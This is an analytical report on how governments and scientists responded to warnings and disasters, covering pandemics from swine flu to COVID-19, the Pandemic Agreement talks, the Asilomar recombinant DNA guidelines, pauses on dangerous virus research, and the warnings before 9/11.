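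But Ford had the cheaper option of stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to see whether the virus spread. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next administration, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating manufacture and vaccination as a single decision. They also thought the scientists had been overconfident about thin evidence.

### SARS and the duty to report

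Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, until February 2003. The International Health Regulations then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, put the toll at more than 8,000 cases and 770 deaths. Quarantine and isolation contained the disease within months.

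WHO's members adopted new regulations in 2005. A government must now assess any unusual outbreak and, if it could become an international emergency, notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, which makes it harder for a government to keep an outbreak quiet. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that the members revised an existing framework rather than creating a new treaty. The legal difference is small because WHO's regulations bind every member that does not formally reject them.

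SARS probably determined the timing of the new rules and some of their content. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, but work on it moved slowly until SARS, after which they completed it in two years. The concealment had made the gap in the rules as obvious as Chernobyl had made a similar gap in 1986, and in both cases specialists had already done much of the drafting.

The regulations also require every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, which costs money. By 2014, after WHO had extended the deadline, only about a third of governments said they had met this requirement. WHO cannot penalise those that fail. The duty to notify has worked somewhat better. WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster on 31 December 2019, within weeks of the first known illnesses, although Chinese officials were slow to share details and to admit that the disease was spreading between people.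 The 2005 regulations have lasted and address the right problems, but they are weakly enforced.

### Reviews after influenza and Ebola

The next two emergencies produced careful reviews, and governments then ignored much of the advice. A new strain of influenza caused a pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than many experts had feared, and some European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Fineberg, who had helped to review the 1976 campaign, led the committee that examined the response and concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The committee's recommendations included a fund of at least $100 million that WHO could spend as soon as an emergency began.

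WHO's members did not create such a fund until 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. WHO had declared an international emergency only in August 2014, months after the disease first crossed a border. Several panels blamed weak health systems in the affected countries and WHO's slow response, and called for better preparation.

Congress quickly approved about $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, including roughly $1 billion over five years to help other countries detect outbreaks. By early 2018 that $1 billion was nearly gone, and the CDC prepared to reduce this work from 49 countries to 10. Congress later replaced some of the funds. President Obama had also set up a White House office to prepare for epidemics, but the Trump administration merged it into other offices in 2018, after about two years.

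Some of the response to Ebola lasted. WHO still has its contingency fund and the emergencies programme it created in 2016. Governments and foundations also launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines against diseases that companies had little commercial reason to study. CEPI was funding work on a related coronavirus when COVID-19 appeared, so it could start supporting COVID-19 vaccine development within weeks. The Option Space notes that Ebola did not lead to a new binding agreement.

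### COVID-19 vaccines and the missing prevention

COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. *The 1918–19 influenza pandemic* (Gorsky, 2021) describes how journalists treated 1918 as the obvious precedent while some historians warned against drawing easy lessons from it. Science is one large difference between the two pandemics. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020, and Britain began giving people an authorised vaccine that December.

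That speed depended on years of earlier work. Researchers had studied the surface proteins of related viruses after SARS and had spent decades developing vaccines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein. Governments then ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Chatham House credits the vaccines and high uptake with the sharp fall in the death rate. But COVAX, an international programme meant to share vaccines fairly, fell short, partly because rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

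DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and September 2020. All were responses to the crisis, and none changed policy to prevent a similar one. The largest provided $2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals, and another gave federal agencies $8.3 billion for the immediate response. Others covered sick pay, small-business loans, veterans' education and benefits for the families of police officers who died of the disease.

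Congress could learn quickly when it had a reason to. It relaxed a rule on emergency loans within about ten weeks of creating the programme, after small businesses complained that they had to spend too much of the money on wages. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that remote work made deeper learning harder because members had fewer chances to exchange ideas. A simpler explanation is that businesses were pressing for a specific, immediate change, while nobody is yet suffering from the next pandemic and pressing Congress to prepare for it.

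The study ended six months after the first law, which is too early to judge prevention. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took seventeen months to pass a law. In December 2022, Congress did pass an act on pandemic preparedness, which created a permanent White House office to coordinate it. But Congress left out a proposed independent commission on the pandemic, and the second Trump administration left the new office with almost no staff in 2025. Unlike Project Impact, the office had a mandate from Congress, so it still exists in law, but the mandate was not enough to keep it working.

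### Whether COVID-19 was a focusing event

Commentators routinely called COVID-19 a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues tested this against the definition developed by Birkland, one of the co-authors. They agreed that the pandemic was rare and harmful, but argued that it was neither sudden nor confined to one area or community. They also argued that officials knew about it before the public did. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January, and most Americans paid little attention until February or March.

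The argument about who knew first is rather weak, since the gap before the first press report was only a week. The slow build-up seems more important, because it gave every side time to form its own account of the disease, the restrictions and who was to blame.

COVID-19 easily attracted attention from the press and Congress. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in six sets of outbreaks since 1995 with mentions of the diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the official record of debates in Congress. By their calculation, an additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter were associated with about 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more stories in the *Times*. For H5N1 bird flu, eight more human cases were associated with 32 per cent more entries. Politicians evidently responded to a disease's potential harm as well as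 its actual toll.

These percentages are unreliable. The estimates for COVID-19 rest on only three of the 103 quarters in the data, and the model uses a logarithmic scale, on which the coefficient for Congress would normally mean a doubling. But the rise in attention was clearly very large, so if attention were enough to bring prevention, it should have done so here.

The 2026 study *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* suggests that COVID-19 may also have weakened the public's response to later disasters. It argues that a flood of information, false claims and political polarisation has left people less responsive to disasters and to the stories advocates tell about them. The study used Google searches to measure interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

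Numbing is only one possible cause. Eighteen hurricanes is a small sample, and a few unusually destructive ones in the first group could produce much of the difference. People also get more of their news without searching Google than they used to. Even if interest in hurricanes fell because of COVID-19, that would not show that legislators have become less likely to act on them.

### The dispute over origin

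Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at a laboratory there. An expert group that WHO appointed said in 2025 that it could not rule out either explanation and that China had not provided the information the group needed.

The Option Space contrasts the disputed origin of COVID-19 with Chernobyl, where the radioactive material clearly came from a Soviet reactor. Chatham House also lists the dispute as one reason COVID-19 led to few, if any, lasting international arrangements. If the virus came from a market, governments should control the trade in live wild animals, but if it came from a laboratory, they should tighten the rules on research with dangerous viruses.

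Yet faster detection, better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment would help against a virus from either source, so the dispute cannot explain why governments did so little of this. It may have done more harm by damaging relations between China and the United States, whose cooperation any strong agreement would need.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members responded to COVID-19 with two sets of rules. In June 2024, they amended the International Health Regulations, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. WHO describes the treaty as legally binding, but as of late 2026 it does not bind any country because it is not yet open for signature.

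The obstacle is an unfinished annex on sharing pathogens. To make tests and vaccines for a new virus, scientists need samples and genetic sequences, many of which will come from poorer countries. Those countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting products. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to settle who counts as a participating manufacturer and what the contracts require.

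Governments had a model for this. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on an influenza framework, still in use, under which companies sign contracts promising WHO a share of their future pandemic vaccines. Extending it is harder because the annex would cover many more pathogens, and because companies can now do much of their work from a genetic sequence without receiving a sample.

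Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In March, African countries rejected the draft annex, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic agreement talks get five more negotiating days*. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that developed countries wanted to let users access sequences anonymously. That would make it almost impossible for developing countries to show that a company had used their data and owed them anything. Mara, in *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*, thinks the talks would have been easier if the main agreement had included firmer commitments on access.

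In September, negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that their positions were converging but they had not reached consensus. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

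The United States will probably not be one of them. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that the American withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026 and that the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments. Several of the companies that would have to supply vaccines are based in the United States.

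The slow progress resembles that of the Convention on Nuclear Safety more than that of the 1986 notification treaty, which was agreed quickly and required little of governments. A promise to hand over a fifth of scarce vaccines would require a large sacrifice from rich countries just when their own voters were demanding doses.

### Panic, neglect and backlash

After Ebola, officials at the World Bank popularised the phrase "cycle of panic and neglect" to describe how governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. American spending partly fits this pattern. In 2001, the main federal grant for helping states prepare for health emergencies was less than $70 million. It rose to more than $900 million for 2002, after somebody posted anthrax letters to politicians and journalists. By 2019, it had fallen to $675 million, or about half the 2002 level after inflation.

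But $675 million was still several times what the states had received before the anthrax letters, so "neglect" is too strong a word for this grant. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern in government organisations. Each panic seems to leave spending somewhat higher than before, though well below what planners thought necessary at the peak.

In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, and that donors would have to provide about $10.5 billion of this on top of what they and governments already spent. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year to help fill the gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. That was about 4 per cent of the estimated gap for those two years. The relief law that the US Congress passed in March 2020 was worth $2 trillion, about 190 times the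 estimated annual gap.

The estimate of need deserves some scepticism, because the organisations that produced it would manage part of the money, and because it depends on what counts as preparedness. Other donors also contribute. But even if the true gap were half as large, the fund would have covered less than a tenth of it. As with hurricanes, politicians have more to gain from relief than from preparation.

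The account fits least well where governments have deliberately dismantled preparations. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials, often in reaction to closures and mask rules. As with gun laws after mass shootings, legislatures drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Opponents of the Pandemic Agreement claimed that it would let WHO impose lockdowns, although its text explicitly denies WHO that power.

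In 2025, the US health department cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine and began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, said mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. As WHO lost American funding, its members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that was about a fifth smaller than planned.

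The people who made these cuts remembered the pandemic well and thought the government's response had been the real danger, so the fading interest that Downs described does not explain the cuts.

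## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments before the work had harmed anyone. Rules followed within two years and are still in force, so a lasting response evidently doesn't require an accident. But the danger turned out to be very small, and the conditions for restraint were unusually good.

### The experiment that caused concern

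Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that recognise particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. A biologist can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the plasmid and the gene as it multiplies.

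In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), one step would have put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, telephoned Berg to object. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg had not planned the bacterial step. The accounts may differ because Mertz was the one most interested in that step.

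Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and no rise in cancer had appeared. This was somewhat reassuring, but Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

### From a letter to a pause

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids using the enzyme EcoRI and put the result into *E. coli*. Many laboratories could now do the same. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the participants discussed them for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. *Science* published their letter that September.

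The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some scientists were by then requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

In July 1974, the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter urged caution, but not deferral, for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. It acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Boyer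 and Cohen both signed it, though they had as much to lose as anyone.

### The meeting

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists also attended, having agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. When one working group proposed detailed restrictions, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without them. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which members of the group had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made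 the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next morning with only four or five votes against, including those of Watson and Cohen. The day after the vote, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

Nobody at Asilomar could measure the risks, so Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that scientists estimate the risk of each experiment, match the precautions to it, and revise both as they learned more.

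| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also limited access, and no sucking up of liquids through a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Also gloves, negative air pressure, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
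| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Also airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too high for now | Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes | None adequate, so scientists should wait |

The weakened bacteria were a form of "biological containment", an idea that the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting. Walls and filters keep an organism in the laboratory, while biological containment makes it likely to die if it escapes. Physical and biological containment could partly replace each other, which gave scientists a reason to develop safer strains.

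The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, which graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. Only one EK2 bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might survive if all of it escaped. The physical barriers therefore remained important.

### Why scientists complied

Every account agrees that all scientists observed the 1974 pause. It lasted seven months, covered only two types of experiment and was set to end with a meeting. The field was also small, and its leading scientists had already stopped their work. A scientist who waited lost little and could expect competitors to wait too.

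Funding mattered more for the guidelines than for the pause. The NIH funded most of this research and could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. But it did not enforce the pause this way (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*), so funding cannot explain compliance before 1975. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found similar conditions in other cases, including a small field, support from journals and a threat of government action. But it found only six cases and called such self-governance rare.

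Scientists sometimes broke safety rules. In the early 1970s, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis persuaded his institution to require other laboratories to sign an agreement on precautions before receiving potentially hazardous viruses. Some of those who signed did not follow it. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

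The guidelines did not apply to private companies unless they took NIH money. Grace reports that companies still followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. An accident could have exposed the new industry to lawsuits and legislation. But these incentives gave outsiders no power over a company that chose not to comply.

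Military work was a more serious omission. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty banning the military use of recombinant DNA. When a Soviet delegate said at the close of the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, his government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme. That programme later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, much like those in the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer.

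### Cambridge and Congress

The new guidelines did not satisfy everyone. In 1976, some Harvard biologists objected to the university's plan for a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked universities to suspend P3 and P4 experiments for three months. The council later extended the suspension. It also appointed a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study the question.

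After months of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council made this law in February 1977. Its ordinance covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones, which the NIH guidelines did not cover. Maryland and New York also passed laws, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the federal, state and local controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

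Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers proposed leaving regulation with the health department. Both proposals would have extended the rules to companies. Scientists who had supported the guidelines lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. They had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for his bill that September, and the House bill of 1978 never reached a final vote.

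The lobbying and the evidence came at the same time, so it is hard to say which defeated the bills. Berg has also suggested that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research.

### How the rules loosened

According to Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the agency did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. Tests designed to find a danger then gave the agency further reasons to relax them. NIH scientists put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus itself infects mice very easily, but the engineered bacteria almost never infected them. By the early 1980s, the NIH had exempted most experiments with the K-12 strain.

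In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most were by then unregulated. The guidelines still apply to riskier work, and institutions with NIH funding must have committees to review it.

This response passes all three tests, although its enforcement was incomplete. The NIH could withhold grants, the rules addressed accidental release, and they were still working in 1985. Relaxing the rules did not make them less durable, because they were meant to change with the evidence.

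### Two verdicts

Berg and Singer, who helped organise the conference, argue that by being candid early, scientists got flexible guidelines and avoided restrictive national legislation. They contrast this with environmental rules that governments impose only after something has gone wrong, or keep after the danger has proved small. The comparison is fair, because a statute would probably have been harder to loosen in 1979 than guidelines that the NIH could amend itself.

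But the scientists' warnings had also helped create the demand for legislation. In March 1977, while Congress was debating the bills, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he would speak out again. Berg replied that speaking out had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had it to do over, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

Critics object to who made the decisions and which topics were left out. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People distributed an open letter saying that biologists could not wisely regulate this research alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering and left its use on humans out of the discussion. *Taking responsibility*,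 an article for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually makes the public distrust them.

Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time was short and the ethical questions were still remote. That is reasonable for a four-day meeting, and a wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement. It is a less convincing defence of the choice of participants. Most of the people who judged the risks of the experiments wanted to do them, and Grace notes that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's.

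There was apparently no disaster to prevent, so nobody can say whether the rules would have prevented one. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Precautions that halve the number of escapes are very useful if each escape causes a mild illness, but if a single escape could start a deadly pandemic, they only double the expected time before it happens. It is also unclear whether the participants would have given up the research permanently if it had looked much more dangerous.

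Some rules would probably have come within a few years even without the conference. A British government working party published its own report in January 1975, a month before the conference, and in 1978 Britain legally required all laboratories, including commercial ones, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work. Berg's letter had prompted the working party, but European scientists had been discussing the hazards since 1971, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. The conference brought the rules sooner and gave American scientists more control over their content.

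### Pauses on dangerous virus research

People often cite Asilomar as a precedent, including those who want to slow AI development, but scientists have rarely repeated it. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counted at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium until they could hold a meeting, and several other possible cases. According to *Trust in Science*, the debate about editing the genes of human embryos followed a similar pattern. In 2015, scientists at an international meeting called it irresponsible to use the technique to create babies. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so.

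Influenza research is a closer test. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, but it lasted a year. As in 1974, the field was small, a few public funders paid for most of the work, and scientists complied. But the pause ended without agreement on whether the experiments were worth the risk.

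Tests in the 1970s indicated that recombinant bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared, and this evidence settled the dispute over recombinant DNA. Evidence could not settle the influenza dispute in the same way. The researchers had deliberately made a dangerous virus spread more easily, to learn which mutations to watch for, so a successful experiment confirmed the hazard.

The US government imposed the next pause itself. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control reported that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, though nobody fell ill. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The near-misses did not involve such experiments, but they made it harder to trust laboratories to contain the resulting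 viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review proposals individually, though it reviewed only a handful.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) found that the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had led to no significant policy changes. That finding is now out of date, because in May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that would require federally funded institutions to screen their research for such risks. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous work in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy.

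Like the NIH guidelines, all these rules relied mainly on federal funding for enforcement, so they did little to constrain private laboratories. They have been much less stable than the guidelines. The government changed its approach in 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2025, so no version has yet proved durable.

### Mirror bacteria and the anniversary meeting

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

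Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells. They thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody attempt or fund it unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. This warning came much earlier in the technology's development than the one in 1974. Grace found no sign that the Asilomar participants were preparing for dangers fifteen years away.

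Restraint is easy for now because hardly anyone is close to building such a bacterium. It may become harder as the technology improves, since the scientists proposed no date or procedure for resuming the work. They also wanted to allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, so somebody will have to decide how close to a living cell that research may get.

Mirror life was also a subject of the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. More than 300 people attended, ISAAA AfriCenter reports, and the agenda was much wider than in 1975, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed for release. An organiser explains in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the original approach equated containment with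 safety, an assumption that makes little sense for a microbe meant to clean up polluted soil.

Participants drafted statements called "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. They published 27. The wider agenda addressed one of the old criticisms, but participants did not produce a single set of rules that a funder could adopt the next day, as the NIH committee did in 1975.

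## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist organisation led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The US government had received several warnings over the previous eight years and had done little about them except prosecute the people it caught. It passed major laws within weeks of the attacks and later reorganised many of its agencies.

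### Warnings from 1993 to 2000

On 26 February 1993, a truck bomb exploded in the garage beneath the World Trade Center, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The FBI traced the truck within days, and prosecutors eventually convicted Yousef and several others. In *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a chapter of its report on the 2001 attacks, the 9/11 Commission calls this work superb but thinks it made people complacent, because the courts seemed able to cope with terrorism. A trial has to prove the defendants' guilt, so prosecutors could not present all their evidence about other people. The public mostly remembered the plotter arrested when he went back to the truck rental office for his $400 deposit. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, people took the bombing as a resilient near-miss.

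In January 1995, police in the Philippines discovered the Bojinka plot, Yousef's plan to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific. An accomplice told them that he and Yousef had also discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. The discovery led to Yousef's capture, but his uncle and fellow plotter, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, escaped and later helped to plan the 2001 attacks. In July 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. Their 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. They completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the 2001 attacks.

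Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, killing 224 people, 12 of them Americans. President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on training camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan, and then relied mainly on the CIA to disrupt the group. The FBI made counterterrorism part of its top priority that year, but in 2000 it still had twice as many agents on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a boat killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. Neither Clinton nor his successor, George W. Bush, retaliated for that attack before September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* suggests that bin Laden may have concluded that attacks of that size carried no risk.

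### Aviation security after Lockerbie and TWA 800

Earlier attacks on aircraft had made officials think mainly about bombs. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. A presidential commission reported in 1990, and that year Congress passed a law pushing the FAA, the aviation regulator, to develop machines that detect explosives.

On 17 July 1996, TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb, but investigators later blamed vapour in a fuel tank. According to *The Plane Truth* (Cobb and Primo, 2003), the crash became the year's biggest news story. Eight days after the crash, Clinton announced the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) says that Congress provided more than $400 million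 within weeks of the commission's first recommendations, largely for explosives detection. The crash thus prompted more spending on aviation security than the Bojinka plot had, although terrorism did not cause it.

The Gore Commission did not mention suicide hijackings, although it did warn of terrorists "not afraid to die", as the website 911plus notes. The FAA also gave bombs priority over hijackings, and its reasons were plausible. No domestic hijacking had occurred for a decade, and officials thought bombs were harder to stop and would kill more people.

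The commission also found that airlines screened passengers laxly, but little came of this finding. Airlines hired contractors to run the checkpoints, and the commission proposed national standards for those companies. *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, examined three rules that followed from the commission's work and found that the FAA had weakened them and missed Congress's deadlines for two. Airlines objected to the cost and delay of some measures, and FlightGlobal reports that they particularly opposed matching every bag to a passenger on domestic flights. *Airline Insecurity* (Yeoman, 2002) describes federal inspectors in the 1990s smuggling guns and grenades past checkpoints at every airport they visited. In September 2001, the FAA was still working on its screening rule after nearly five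 years.

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland treats aviation security as a series of incidents and distinguishes between making policy and implementing it. That distinction fits these years well, because Lockerbie and TWA 800 both led to commissions, money and written rules, but the airlines and the FAA determined how much changed at airports.

### Why the warnings led to so little

The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. People had already thought of using aircraft as weapons. In August 1999, the FAA's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking as a possibility but considered it unlikely, because hijackers would want to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Garvey, who headed the FAA in 2001, later testified that the agency had no solid intelligence that such an attack was even possible inside the United States. The failure of imagination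 was that nobody acted on the scenario, for example by looking for extremists who were learning to fly large jets or asking what would stop a hijacker who wanted to die. When the FBI arrested a suspicious student at a Minnesota flight school in August 2001, the CIA's leaders received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" but did not connect it to a plot.

Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, so a limited response seemed reasonable at the time. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, complained that some officials in effect treated it as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every couple of years. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its camps, as practically inconceivable. The commission could not find a national poll from 2000 or the first eight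 months of 2001 that had asked about terrorism. A president who wanted a much larger effort would have had to persuade the public first, and neither Clinton nor Bush tried.

The management failures resemble the poor communication before the crash of TWA flight 514. In January 2000, the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. In March, it received a report that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put either man on a watchlist or tell the FBI about them, and both took part in the hijackings. The FBI also had legal concerns about sharing information, because the Justice Department had restricted what intelligence investigators could tell prosecutors.

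Better communication might not have stopped the plot. The commission thought a watchlist alone would probably not have been enough, because al-Qaeda replaced people who could not enter the country. Clarke conceded that his own proposals would not have prevented the attacks even if Bush had adopted them at once. He also estimated that the government had received at least tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and the relevant ones are much easier to pick out afterwards.

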